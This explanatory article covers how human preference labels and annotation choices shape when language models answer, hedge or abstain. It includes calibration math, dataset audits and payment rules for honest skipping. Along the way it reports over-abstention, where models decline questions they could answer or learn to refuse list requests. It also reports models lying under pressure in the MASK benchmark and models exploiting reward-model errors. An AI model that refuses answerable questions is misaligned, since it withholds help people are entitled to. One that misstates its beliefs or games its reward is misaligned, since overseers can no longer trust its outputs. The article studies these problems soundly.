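# Human feedback for teaching language models when not to answer

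## How human ratings train a model, and what it means not to answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers pay annotators to label questions or judge answers. In RLHF, annotators compare several answers to the same question and record which are better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers adopted the method because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to write down the rules for one. The same judgements also teach the model what to do when it has no reliable answer. This training can fail by teaching the model to guess or to decline questions it could have answered.

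*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the question of who wrote "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know". The model's answer is Jacob Devlin, in 2019, but the first author was Saurav Kadavath and that paper appeared in 2022.

A model that lacks the fact can reply in at least four ways. It can guess. It can hedge, giving the same guess with words that express doubt ("possibly Jacob Devlin"). It can abstain, declining to answer because it has no reliable answer ("I don't know"). Or it can ask a clarifying question, such as which field the paper is in, though that would help little here because the title already identifies a single paper.

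### Three sources of uncertainty

The best reply depends on the source of the doubt, which is sometimes the question itself. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, use the example "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" Films of that name came out in 1967 and 2006, so the question is ambiguous, meaning it has several reasonable readings with different answers. Even a model that knew everything about cinema would have to ask which film the user meant or give both dates. Other questions are unanswerable. They have no correct answer in the material supplied, or none at all, often because they rest on a false premise.

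The question of who wrote the paper has one right answer, which the model doesn't know. The annotator comparing the four replies may not know it either, since annotators and models often know different things. The annotator's lack of knowledge doesn't change the right answer or what the model knows, but it does affect the label.

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, sorts the causes of abstention into the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The scheme describes a finished system in use, so it leaves out the annotator. The "human values" category covers safety refusals, where a model withholds an answer because it could do harm. A model may know how to pick a lock and still refuse to explain it, so a safety refusal differs from saying "I don't know". In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that refusing never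 breaks the document's absolute prohibitions, but that overcautious refusal has serious downsides.

These acts are less separate inside a model. Itai and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the feature calling for abstention: an ambiguous topic, an invented name or a harmful request. For each cause, they averaged the difference in the model's internal activations over 64 pairs to get a "direction". Adding a direction to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, made it abstain more, and subtracting the direction made it abstain less. A direction computed for one cause also shifted abstention for the others, and adding one made the model decline more questions that it should have answered. Training against harmful answers might therefore also make a model say "I don't know" more often, although this experiment involved no training. The category of questions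 meant to lie beyond the model's knowledge is debatable, because they concern invented things, such as the author of a novel that does not exist, and no amount of knowledge would supply an answer, though a model may barely distinguish an invented novel from an obscure real one.

*EARS* (2026) cites a benchmark on which language models struggled to identify why they were uncertain. If a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question but treats the question as ambiguous, it will ask the user for details that cannot help it answer.

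Researchers define abstention differently. Wen and colleagues treat it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and replies that set out several views without choosing one. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) count "I am not sure" as abstention, as well as "Leopards don't have wings" in reply to a question that assumes they do. Studies with these broad definitions will report more abstention than studies that count only a plain "I don't know". The plain cases are easy to spot. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), two annotators agreed 98.3% of the time on whether the opening of a reply was an abstention or an answer. But the researchers had chosen openings that matched standard phrases, so the figure is weak evidence of how often annotators would agree about hedges.

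### From ratings to behaviour

After its first stage of training, a language model predicts the next word of a text. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that turned such a model into InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method became standard.

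A team of about 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are replies of the desired kind, and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Imitation teaches a model to say "I don't know" only where the demonstrations include that reply.

The contractors next produced preference labels, each recording which of two answers is better. For each of 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine of the model's own replies. Each ranking yielded between 6 pairs, for four replies, and 36, for nine. Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a different person would have given the opposite label more than a quarter of the time.

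The pairs then served to train a reward model, a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, links those numbers to the annotators' choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives the guess "Jacob Devlin" a score of 1.5 and "I don't know" a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that annotators will prefer the guess 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. In training, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the guess and 1.31 if the annotator picked "I don't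 know". If annotators choose the guess 73 times in 100, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1.

The formula doesn't record why an annotator preferred one reply to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the score as a local approximation that stands for whatever features of the reply the annotator was using. A single score can therefore combine a preference for a confident tone with a preference for true statements. The textbook also warns that if the rejected reply in every pair is obviously bad, the data may teach the model coarse preferences about refusal or format but not subtle differences in truthfulness.

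The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes replies to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each reply, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. No person rates replies at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted from the version trained on demonstrations, because a model optimized too strongly for the score learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

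Even with the penalty, this step can turn annotators' mild preference for one reply into a model that almost always gives it. If the penalty has weight β, the optimal model multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If β = 0.2 and the model starts out giving the guess and the abstention equally often, the difference of 1 between the two scores above makes the guess e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the abstention. The trained model guesses more than 99% of the time, although 27 annotators in 100 preferred "I don't know".

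InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained from GPT-3 with human ratings, made things up 21% of the time on tasks where the reply should use only information in the prompt, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the training also left it too cautious in some cases, giving long, hedging answers to simple questions, and too credulous in others, failing to notice false premises.

Training recipes have since grown longer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in November 2026, describes RLHF as one part of a larger process. Developers now combine it with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking answers against known correct ones. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Lambert sees the preference stage as the one that mainly shapes style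 and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and how a model words its doubt is partly a matter of style.

### Calibration and coverage

To abstain well, a model needs some estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often its answers are right. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. The table groups ten hypothetical answers by confidence. Its last two columns show what would happen if the model answered only at or above each row's confidence level and abstained otherwise.

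| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy in group | Gap | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 10 points | 40% | 100% |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points | 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 points | 100% | 70% |

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

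ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

For the table, this gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 points. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the groups are weighted because they differ in size, and without weights a handful of answers could count as much as hundreds.

The measure has known weaknesses. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) points out that it is sensitive to how answers are grouped. For example, if the ten answers are put into a single group, their average confidence is 74% and their accuracy is 70%. The error falls from 12 points to 4 because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. A low error also does not guarantee useful confidence. A model that gave 70% confidence to all ten answers would have an error of zero,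 but its confidence would not help in choosing which questions to decline.

Coverage is the share of questions that a model attempts. In the table, raising the threshold for answering from 50% to 90% increases accuracy on answered questions from 70% to 100% but reduces coverage from 100% to 40%. Accuracy alone doesn't show this drop in coverage, which is why *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) keeps the two figures separate. A model that always abstains makes no errors but has zero coverage.

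Yang and colleagues measure the loss of correct answers more directly. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the model used to answer correctly and now declines, a failure called over-abstention. With the bar at 90%, that is three of seven, or 43%. Their prudence score, roughly the share of the remaining questions that the model declines, is three of three at the same bar. Their "honesty score" is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. It is 79% with the bar at 90% and 60% with the bar at 70%. By this measure the stricter model is better, although it leaves six of the ten questions unanswered. Someone who loses little from a wrong answer might reasonably choose the model with the 70% bar.

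### Honesty, accuracy and modesty

For the purposes of abstention, a model is honest when its assertions match what it has grounds to believe. This differs from being correct. A model whose training texts all gave the same wrong date can repeat that date honestly. A model with no information about who wrote a paper might name the right person by luck, but it would still lack grounds for stating the name as fact.

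Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured accuracy and honesty separately. They first asked each model for a statement about a fact in a setting that gave it a reason to lie. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They measured accuracy by comparing belief with fact, and honesty by comparing statement with belief. Across 27 models, none newer than early 2025, accuracy generally rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). However, a false statement counts as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief about the fact, so a name invented on the spot would not count.

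Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, set a standard that such a name would not meet. They build on the philosopher Paul Grice, whose rules for cooperative conversation include "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." They argue that how much evidence is adequate depends on what the listener stands to lose. Someone who has read the forecast can tell a friend going on a short walk that it will stay dry, but should add that the forecast may be wrong if the friend is planning a hike that rain would make dangerous.

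A model can sound modest and still mislead the user. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that a speaker can be dishonest by saying too little, as when St Athanasius, asked by his pursuers where Athanasius was, replied "Not far away" and rowed past them. A model misinforms the user if it says "I don't know" when it has good grounds for an answer. It also does so if it puts "I think" in front of every sentence, because the user can no longer tell the doubtful claims from the solid ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a question put to someone uncertain may be a request for a best guess or for a probability, so "Jacob Devlin" could be an honest reply to a user who wanted a best guess.

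All of this assumes that someone can find out what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot do so. Experimenters instead infer beliefs from behaviour, and their tests can disagree. If a model wrongly names Jacob Devlin as the paper's author every time, then by Ren and colleagues' test it holds a belief and states it honestly. Yang and colleagues infer knowledge from correct answers, so by their test the same model does not know who wrote the paper and should say so.

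## How annotators judge that a question is unanswerable or ambiguous

Annotators sometimes label the question itself, rather than a model's reply to it, as having one answer, several or none. Developers use these labels to train models to abstain and to test whether they abstain at the right times. For most questions, an annotator can't prove that no answer exists, so a label of "no answer" may mean only that the annotator looked for one and didn't find it.

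### Questions written to have no answer

One way around this problem is to have people write unanswerable questions on purpose. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) did this for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which a system must answer from a given paragraph or abstain. The researchers asked crowdworkers to write up to five questions per paragraph that were "impossible to answer based on the paragraph alone". Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it. A worker asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the eagle act was the plausible wrong answer. Workers earned $10.50 an hour and were asked to spend seven minutes on each paragraph. They wrote 53,775 unanswerable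 questions.

Rajpurkar and colleagues labeled a question unanswerable if its writer intended it to be, and used votes only to measure human accuracy. About five other workers answered each test question, and the majority answer counted, with ties between answering and abstaining going to answering. These majority answers scored 89.5 out of 100 on F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the recorded one. On unanswerable questions, only abstaining earned credit. About half of the wrong answers to these questions were the plausible but incorrect answer that the writer had identified in the paragraph. The researchers also read 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that the paragraph did answer 7 of them.

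### Searching a page for an answer

Google's Natural Questions dataset, released in 2019, consists of questions that people typed into a search engine without knowing whether any page would answer them. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) describes the annotators' task. Each annotator receives a question and one Wikipedia page and selects a paragraph that contains enough information to answer the question, then a short answer within it if there is one. If the page has no answer, or if the answer is spread across several paragraphs, the annotator marks the question unanswerable. Annotators marked half of the training questions this way. The pages average 131 paragraphs, so an annotator can easily miss an answer.

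Five annotators judge each question in the development set, which researchers use to check their systems. A question counts as answerable if at least two of them select an answer. Asai and Choi calculated that pairs of annotators agree on whether a question has an answer 78.9% of the time.

When annotators disagree, the label can depend on the voting rule. For example, given the query "who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day" and the article on the film, two of five annotators might find the answer, Vivica A. Fox, while three find nothing. Under the rule for Natural Questions, the question is answerable and a model that abstains is wrong, but under a simple majority, it is unanswerable and a model that names Fox is wrong. With only one annotator, the label would depend on which of the five saw the page.

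*TyDi QA-WANA* (Riley, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025) has 28,197 questions in ten language varieties of West Asia and North Africa. One annotator labels each training question, while three label each test question and the majority decides. For a Turkish question about how many types of acid there are, two annotators answered "two" and one found no answer, so the "no answer" vote was discarded. For an Azerbaijani question about when Ukraine adopted its first constitution, two found no answer and the third chose 28 June, which the article gives only as the date of Constitution Day. The majority rule removes a mistake in this case, but it would also remove a correct answer that only the most careful annotator had noticed.

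A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose first that the page contains the answer but each annotator has only a 40% chance of finding it. Then suppose that the page has no answer and each annotator has a 10% chance of selecting something anyway. If the annotators make their mistakes independently, the rules lead to these errors:

| An answer counts if it comes from | Label when two of five find an answer | Real answers missed | False answers accepted |
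|---|---|---|---|
| The only annotator | Depends on the annotator | 60% | 10% |
| At least one of five | Answerable | 8% | 41% |
| At least two of five | Answerable | 34% | 8% |
| At least three of five | Unanswerable | 68% | 1% |

For an answer this hard to find, a majority vote does worse than a single annotator, because most annotators miss it. The lower threshold in Natural Questions makes sense if annotators overlook answers more often than they invent them.

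Researchers can also keep only the questions on which all annotators agree. SelfAware, a dataset presented in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), combines 2,337 answerable questions with 1,032 unanswerable ones. Three analysts reviewed 2,858 candidates for the unanswerable set, drawn from sites such as Quora, and kept only those that all three judged unanswerable. Requiring unanimity makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the borderline cases, on which a model may most need practice.

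### Several answers to one question

An annotator checking whether a question is ambiguous can't stop at the first answer. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) asked workers to find every plausible answer in the English Wikipedia to each of 14,042 queries from Natural Questions. The workers also rewrote the question for each answer, changing as little as possible, so that only that answer fitted. A query about when the first Harry Potter film came out became two questions, one about the premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square (4 November 2001) and one about the release in cinemas (16 November).

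A question counted as ambiguous if its final list had more than one answer. The workers did not vote on whether it was ambiguous. Two workers searched separately for answers to each development and test question. If their results differed, a third worker reviewed them and could combine the valid answers from both, so the final list could include an answer that only one worker had found.

The two searchers often found different answers, and their lists matched with an average F1 of only 60.8. For comparison, the F1 is 67 if one worker lists both Harry Potter dates and the other lists only the cinema release. Agreement was much higher after the third worker's review, at 89.0 between workers and the paper's co-authors on a sample of 50 questions. People therefore seem better at recognising a valid answer than at thinking of every possible reading.

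The share of ambiguous questions also depends on how much searching people do. In the training set, where one worker searched and nobody reviewed the result, 47% of questions had several answers, compared with 51% in the development set and 56% in the test set. Min and colleagues think the training figure is lower because only one worker searched, while the test set also contains more difficult questions.

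A model should not always ask for clarification when a question is labeled ambiguous. For example, someone who asks when a Harry Potter film came out probably wants the cinema release date. The instructions also produced some of the ambiguity. If the answer depended on when the question was asked, as in "When does the new family guy season come out?", workers had to list up to three recent events, although the user presumably wanted only the latest.

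*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions that are obviously ambiguous from questions whose ambiguity is apparent only to someone who knows the facts. The Harry Potter query seems clear until the reader learns about the premiere. An annotator who doesn't look this up will label the query unambiguous, and a model that lacks the same fact will have no reason to ask which date the user wants.

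### Questions with a false premise

To spot a false premise, an annotator must know something that the person asking did not. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) supplied this knowledge in *CREPE* by showing annotators questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each with its most upvoted comment. Annotators judged whether the commenter had identified a false assumption in the question and, if so, wrote down the assumption and a correction. For example, one user asked how power plants store current, and the top commenter replied that they don't store it. Two annotators labelled each question, and others settled disagreements by majority. About a quarter of the 8,466 labelled questions had a false premise.

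People labeled questions much more accurately when they could see the top comment. Yu and colleagues asked people to label 186 questions with the comment and 186 using only a web search. With the comment, people scored 85.1 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. With only a web search, they scored 70.9. The researchers examined 44 of the errors that people made without the comment. In 34% of them, the question could be read in more than one way. For example, "Why is Hydrogen so common on Earth" has a false premise if it refers to hydrogen gas, which is rare on Earth, but not if it refers to hydrogen atoms. In another 23%, web sources contradicted each other, and in 9%, people disagreed about whether the false premise was important enough to correct.

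The count also depends on the definition of a false premise. Another team had found false premises in only 10% of questions from the same forum, because it did not count premises that the comment only partly rejected.

Earlier datasets treat questions with false premises as unanswerable, but Yu and colleagues argue that a model can answer them by correcting the premise. A model trained to say "I don't know" to every question labeled "unanswerable" may withhold the correction the user needs.

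### Agreement in newer datasets

A high rate of agreement does not always show that annotators can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If they mark almost every question the same way, they will mostly agree even if they choose at random which few to mark differently. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

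For *Do we need to answer that question?* (2026), two annotators scored the answerability of 7,124 questions about natural conversations. They gave the same score 80% of the time, but kappa was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that the annotators would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance.

The difference is larger in *MARCH* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous questions that take several steps of reasoning. Five graduate-level annotators checked a sample of 60 and agreed unanimously on ambiguity in 96.7% of cases, yet kappa was only 0.589. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 95%, so nearly all the judgements must have been the same. The sample supports the dataset's labels, but it is weak evidence of how well these annotators would separate ambiguous questions from clear ones.

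Checking answers is also harder when a question has more than one. For *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), whose questions are machine-generated, three annotators checked the recorded answers against Wikipedia and the database Wikidata. They agreed less about answers to ambiguous questions than about answers to unambiguous ones.

A clear question may also have conflicting answers because the sources disagree. For *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025), two annotators spent 52 hours writing such questions from fact-checking material that included evidence for and against claims. They recorded which evidence supported each answer and marked the pairs of answers that conflicted. A label of "unanswerable" would lose this information, which a model can use to report the disagreement and say who holds which view.

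### Audits of "unanswerable" labels

Asai and Choi made the most detailed check of questions labeled "no answer." They took 450 questions from Natural Questions that every annotator had marked as having no answer and searched the web for answers themselves. They also recruited native speakers to do the same for 350 TyDi QA questions in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu.

Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) built *TyDi QA* by showing people the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asking them to write questions they wanted answered. A Google search then paired each question with one Wikipedia article. Depending on the language, 46% to 82% of the questions had no answer in that article. The table shows Asai and Choi's findings for the five languages combined.

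| Why annotators had found no answer | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|
| The question asks for a fact that is not in the page's text | 25% | 61% |
| The answer is a longer explanation that no single paragraph gives | 20% | 7% |
| The answer requires combining several facts | 6% | 15% |
| The question is vague, subjective or badly formed | 38% | 8% |
| The answer is on the page, but annotators missed it | 8% | 7% |
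| The question has a false premise | 3% | 2% |

In Natural Questions, 51% of the questions were valid but not answered in a single paragraph of the page, and another 8% had an answer on the page that every annotator missed. Asai and Choi give the query about Will Smith's girlfriend as one example of a missed answer. No voting rule could have corrected these labels, because the annotators all agreed. Another 38% of the questions were too unclear to have a single answer, and 3% had a false premise. In TyDi QA, about five in six were valid questions whose answer was elsewhere or spread across several paragraphs.

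These categories are matters of judgement. The two researchers agreed on about 70% of the first 100 questions from Natural Questions before they discussed their differences, and on over 90% of new questions afterwards. The 51% also includes a few questions for which they found no answer on the web.

TyDi QA removed tables and information boxes from its articles before annotators saw them, so some of the missing answers were in the removed parts of the same article. In the Korean sample, this was true for 13 of 54 factual questions.

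An earlier paper, *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), examined 100 items marked unanswerable in Natural Questions and found that 20% were not questions, such as "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour". Asai and Choi suggest that annotators edit unclear queries or ask a follow-up question instead of marking them unanswerable. This would separate queries that need clarification from questions that have no answer.

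Mislabelling also affects tests of newer methods, because a detector can be marked wrong when it is right. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports a check of 100 cases in which a detector disagreed with the label, half from SQuAD and half from Natural Questions. The label appeared wrong in 26 of them, including 11 of the 25 that Natural Questions lists as unanswerable. These are not error rates for the datasets as a whole, since the researchers looked only at the detector's apparent mistakes, where wrong labels are more likely.

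Annotators also make the opposite mistake and record answers that the text does not support. For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reviewed yes-or-no questions that already had a recorded answer. They judged 9% of those from TyDi QA unanswerable, and 13% of those in BoolQ-X, a set drawn from the BoolQ dataset. One BoolQ question is whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage doesn't mention Australia.

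### Not answerable from this page

Most of the labels that Asai and Choi questioned were correct by the rules of the task. The annotators had to decide whether one page contained the answer, and it did not. Developers and researchers misread such a label when they take it to mean that the question itself is unanswerable.

SQuAD 2.0 pairs the question "Who discovered Y. pestis?" with a paragraph reporting a 2011 finding that a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death. The paragraph does not name the discoverer, so a system that may use only the paragraph should abstain. But it is well known that Alexandre Yersin identified the bacterium in 1894, so a general chatbot that replied "I don't know" would be unhelpful.

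Whether a question is answerable depends on which sources the answer may come from. Asai and Choi could find no web page giving the Japanese runner Yuta Shitara's best 10,000-metre time, although he must have had one. More searching would not, however, settle "Did we invent math or discover it?", a question in SelfAware. An honest model might abstain on both questions, but it should give different reasons. The annotators' labels do not show what a particular model knows.

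*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses separate test sets for information missing from the question, information missing from the supplied text, and questions that nobody can settle. In one set, each question appears twice with different labels, once with the paragraph needed to answer it and once with a similar paragraph that lacks the answer. The study takes its labels from the original datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly uses AmbigQA's labels to test whether models recognise ambiguity. Labelling decisions from 2018 and 2020 thus still affect how researchers score current models.

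### What a model learns from wrong labels

A model trained to reproduce annotators' labels learns when annotators tend to find an answer, so it can learn to decline answerable questions whose answers are hard to find. Suppose again that each annotator has a 40% chance of finding the answer to a certain kind of question. If one annotator labels each training question, 60% of these questions will be labeled "no answer", even though all of them have answers. A model that can't tell the questions apart does best by giving "no answer" a probability of 60%, so it will abstain if its cut-off is 50%.

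Asai and Choi trained a classifier to predict whether questions in Natural Questions were answerable from the question alone, without the page. It was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for always guessing the more common label. Some of its correct predictions were for requests for lists, such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world". Annotators often mark these unanswerable because no single paragraph contains the whole list. A chatbot trained on the same labels could learn from the wording to decline requests for lists, even when it could easily write one.

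Reinforcement learning can pass on the same errors through the reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) introduced SUM, a dataset of maths problems that a language model edited to make them unanswerable. Two of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of 300 and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.519. They judged that 87% of the edits by the better of two models had worked, and used that model to make the training set.

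Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model on this set. If a problem is labeled "unanswerable", the model earns 0.3 points for saying "I don't know", another 0.7 if its explanation of what is missing matches a reference explanation, and nothing for an answer. If the label is "answerable", the model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 1 point for "I don't know". When an edit has failed and a problem labeled "unanswerable" can still be solved, the model therefore earns nothing for the correct solution. It gets the full reward only by matching the reference explanation, even though nothing may be missing from the problem.

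A few scattered errors of this kind should do little harm. Suppose the model can solve 90% of a certain kind of problem, and a share m of these solvable problems is wrongly labelled "unanswerable". The model earns 0.9 × (1 − m) on average by answering and at most m − (1 − m) by abstaining, so abstaining earns more only if m exceeds about 66%. Random mistakes are unlikely to reach that level. But errors may cluster in one recognisable kind of problem, for instance if the editing model keeps failing in the same way. The model being trained could then learn to abstain on that kind of problem and still perform well on the rest.

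Labels that wrongly record an answer have the opposite effect. A model trained on the Nintendo question learns to say yes or no when the passage doesn't settle the matter, because training treats "I can't tell" as an error.

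## How annotators record their own doubt, and what the reward model learns from it

An annotator labeling a question can mark it "no answer", but one comparing two replies often has no such option. Suppose one reply names Jacob Devlin as the first author of "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" and the other names Saurav Kadavath. An annotator who has never heard of the paper might mark a tie, skip the pair, pick a name at random or pick the reply that reads better. All four choices come from the same doubt, but they affect the reward model differently.

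### Ties, skips and degrees of preference

The simplest interface has one option for each reply, so annotators must choose even when they see no difference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine, and the two replies are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The dataset records the first as better. Another team trained ten reward models on this dataset, and the models' scores for the two replies differed by only 0.0027 on average.

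Other interfaces let annotators decline to choose. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes one used to train GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a quotation from a web page. Annotators saw two answers and checked whether each was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. They then chose the better answer, marked a tie because both were good or both were bad, or selected "Genuinely unsure". The instructions suggested "unsure" for questions that made no sense.

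The same instructions discouraged all three alternatives. Annotators were told to "try and find a reason to select one answer over the other", and the suggested reasons were that an answer was more helpful, took less reading or used more natural English. An annotator who can't tell which of two answers is true may choose the shorter one, which teaches the reward model to favour short answers. The quotations make this less likely, because they let the annotator judge an answer without already knowing the facts. Annotators who needed more information to be convinced had to mark the answer unsupported, so their ignorance often counted against the answer instead of producing a tie.

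GopherCite's annotators could also skip questions. A skip leaves no label, so it can change which questions a study covers. Menick and colleagues started with 307 test questions from Natural Questions, but because of skips, only 115 had a rating for every system they wanted to compare. They reported results for those 115. If annotators skipped the questions they found hardest to judge, the results cover an easier set than the original.

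In some interfaces, annotators also record how much better the preferred reply is. For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, they chose a reply and then graded the difference, with "negligibly better / unsure" as the lowest grade. An annotator who knows that two replies are equally good and one who has no idea which is right would both give this grade. For HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, annotators scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. Equal scores amount to a tie, and the scores also show whether both replies were good or both were bad.

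### Paying annotators to skip

Annotators also need a reason to admit doubt. Someone who earns a fixed amount for each correct answer loses nothing by guessing, while pressing an "I'm not sure" button gives up the chance of being paid. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule that rewards honest skipping. The employer hides some test questions with known answers among the others and chooses a threshold T, the confidence below which workers should skip. The worker's pay depends only on the test questions. It starts at a base amount. Each right answer multiplies it by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

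In one example, T is 1/2, there are three test questions and the maximum pay is 80 cents. Each right answer doubles the pay, so the base amount must be 80 × (1/2)³ = 10 cents.

| Result on the three test questions | Pay |
|---|---|
| Three right | 80 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 40 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 20 cents |
| Three skipped | 10 cents |
| At least one wrong | Nothing |

Suppose a worker's other answers have brought the pay to R cents, and the worker is unsure about one more question. Skipping it leaves the pay at R. A correct answer doubles the pay to 2R, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. If the worker has probability p of being right, answering pays 2pR on average, which is more than R only if p is above 1/2. For a different threshold T, a correct answer raises the pay to R/T, so answering pays pR/T on average, which is more than R only if p is above T.

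The pay already at stake cancels out of this comparison, so the worker can decide about each question separately. For example, a worker who is 90%, 70% and 40% sure of three answers should give the first two and skip the third. That earns 10 × 1.8 × 1.4 = 25.2 cents on average. Answering the third as well would multiply the average by 0.8, reducing it to 20.2 cents. The worker doesn't know which questions are tests, so they have to treat every question this way.

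Other rules also reward honest skipping. An employer could pay for each question separately and add up the payments, with 26.7 cents for a right answer, 13.3 for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. A worker would again do best by answering only when more than 50% sure. But on yes-or-no questions, a worker who answered at random or skipped everything would average 40 cents, compared with 10 cents under the multiplying rule.

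Shah and Zhou proved that theirs is the only rule that meets two conditions. It must make workers strictly better off when they answer above the threshold and skip below it, and it must pay the minimum to anyone whose attempted test answers are all wrong. They call the second condition "no free lunch". The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly T. This worker must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so whatever happens on the other questions,

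T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

If the minimum pay is zero, a worker who gets one test question wrong and skips the rest is paid zero, by the second condition. If the worker instead answers one of the skipped questions, then by the equation, a weighted average of the pay for a right answer and the pay for a wrong one must equal zero. Pay can't be negative, so both amounts must be zero. Repeating this step shows that a single wrong answer always reduces the pay to zero, however many other answers are right. The "wrong" term therefore drops out of the equation, leaving pay if right = (pay if skipped) / T, which is the multiplying rule.

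Shah and Zhou showed that no payment rule can give nothing to workers who skip every question and still get honest skips from everyone. A worker who knew none of the answers would have nothing to lose by guessing. This is why three skips earn 10 cents, even though they contribute no labels and an employer might prefer to pay nothing for them.

The rule also extends to degrees of confidence. An employer might want workers to skip a question when they are less than 50% confident, mark "moderately sure" from 50% to 75%, and mark "absolutely sure" above that. Shah and Zhou's general formula gives one set of multipliers that achieves this. A "moderately sure" answer multiplies the worker's pay by 1.25 if right and 0.75 if wrong, while an "absolutely sure" answer multiplies it by 1.5 if right and 0 if wrong. At 75% confidence, both levels multiply pay by 1.125 on average, so the worker has no reason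 to overstate or understate their confidence.

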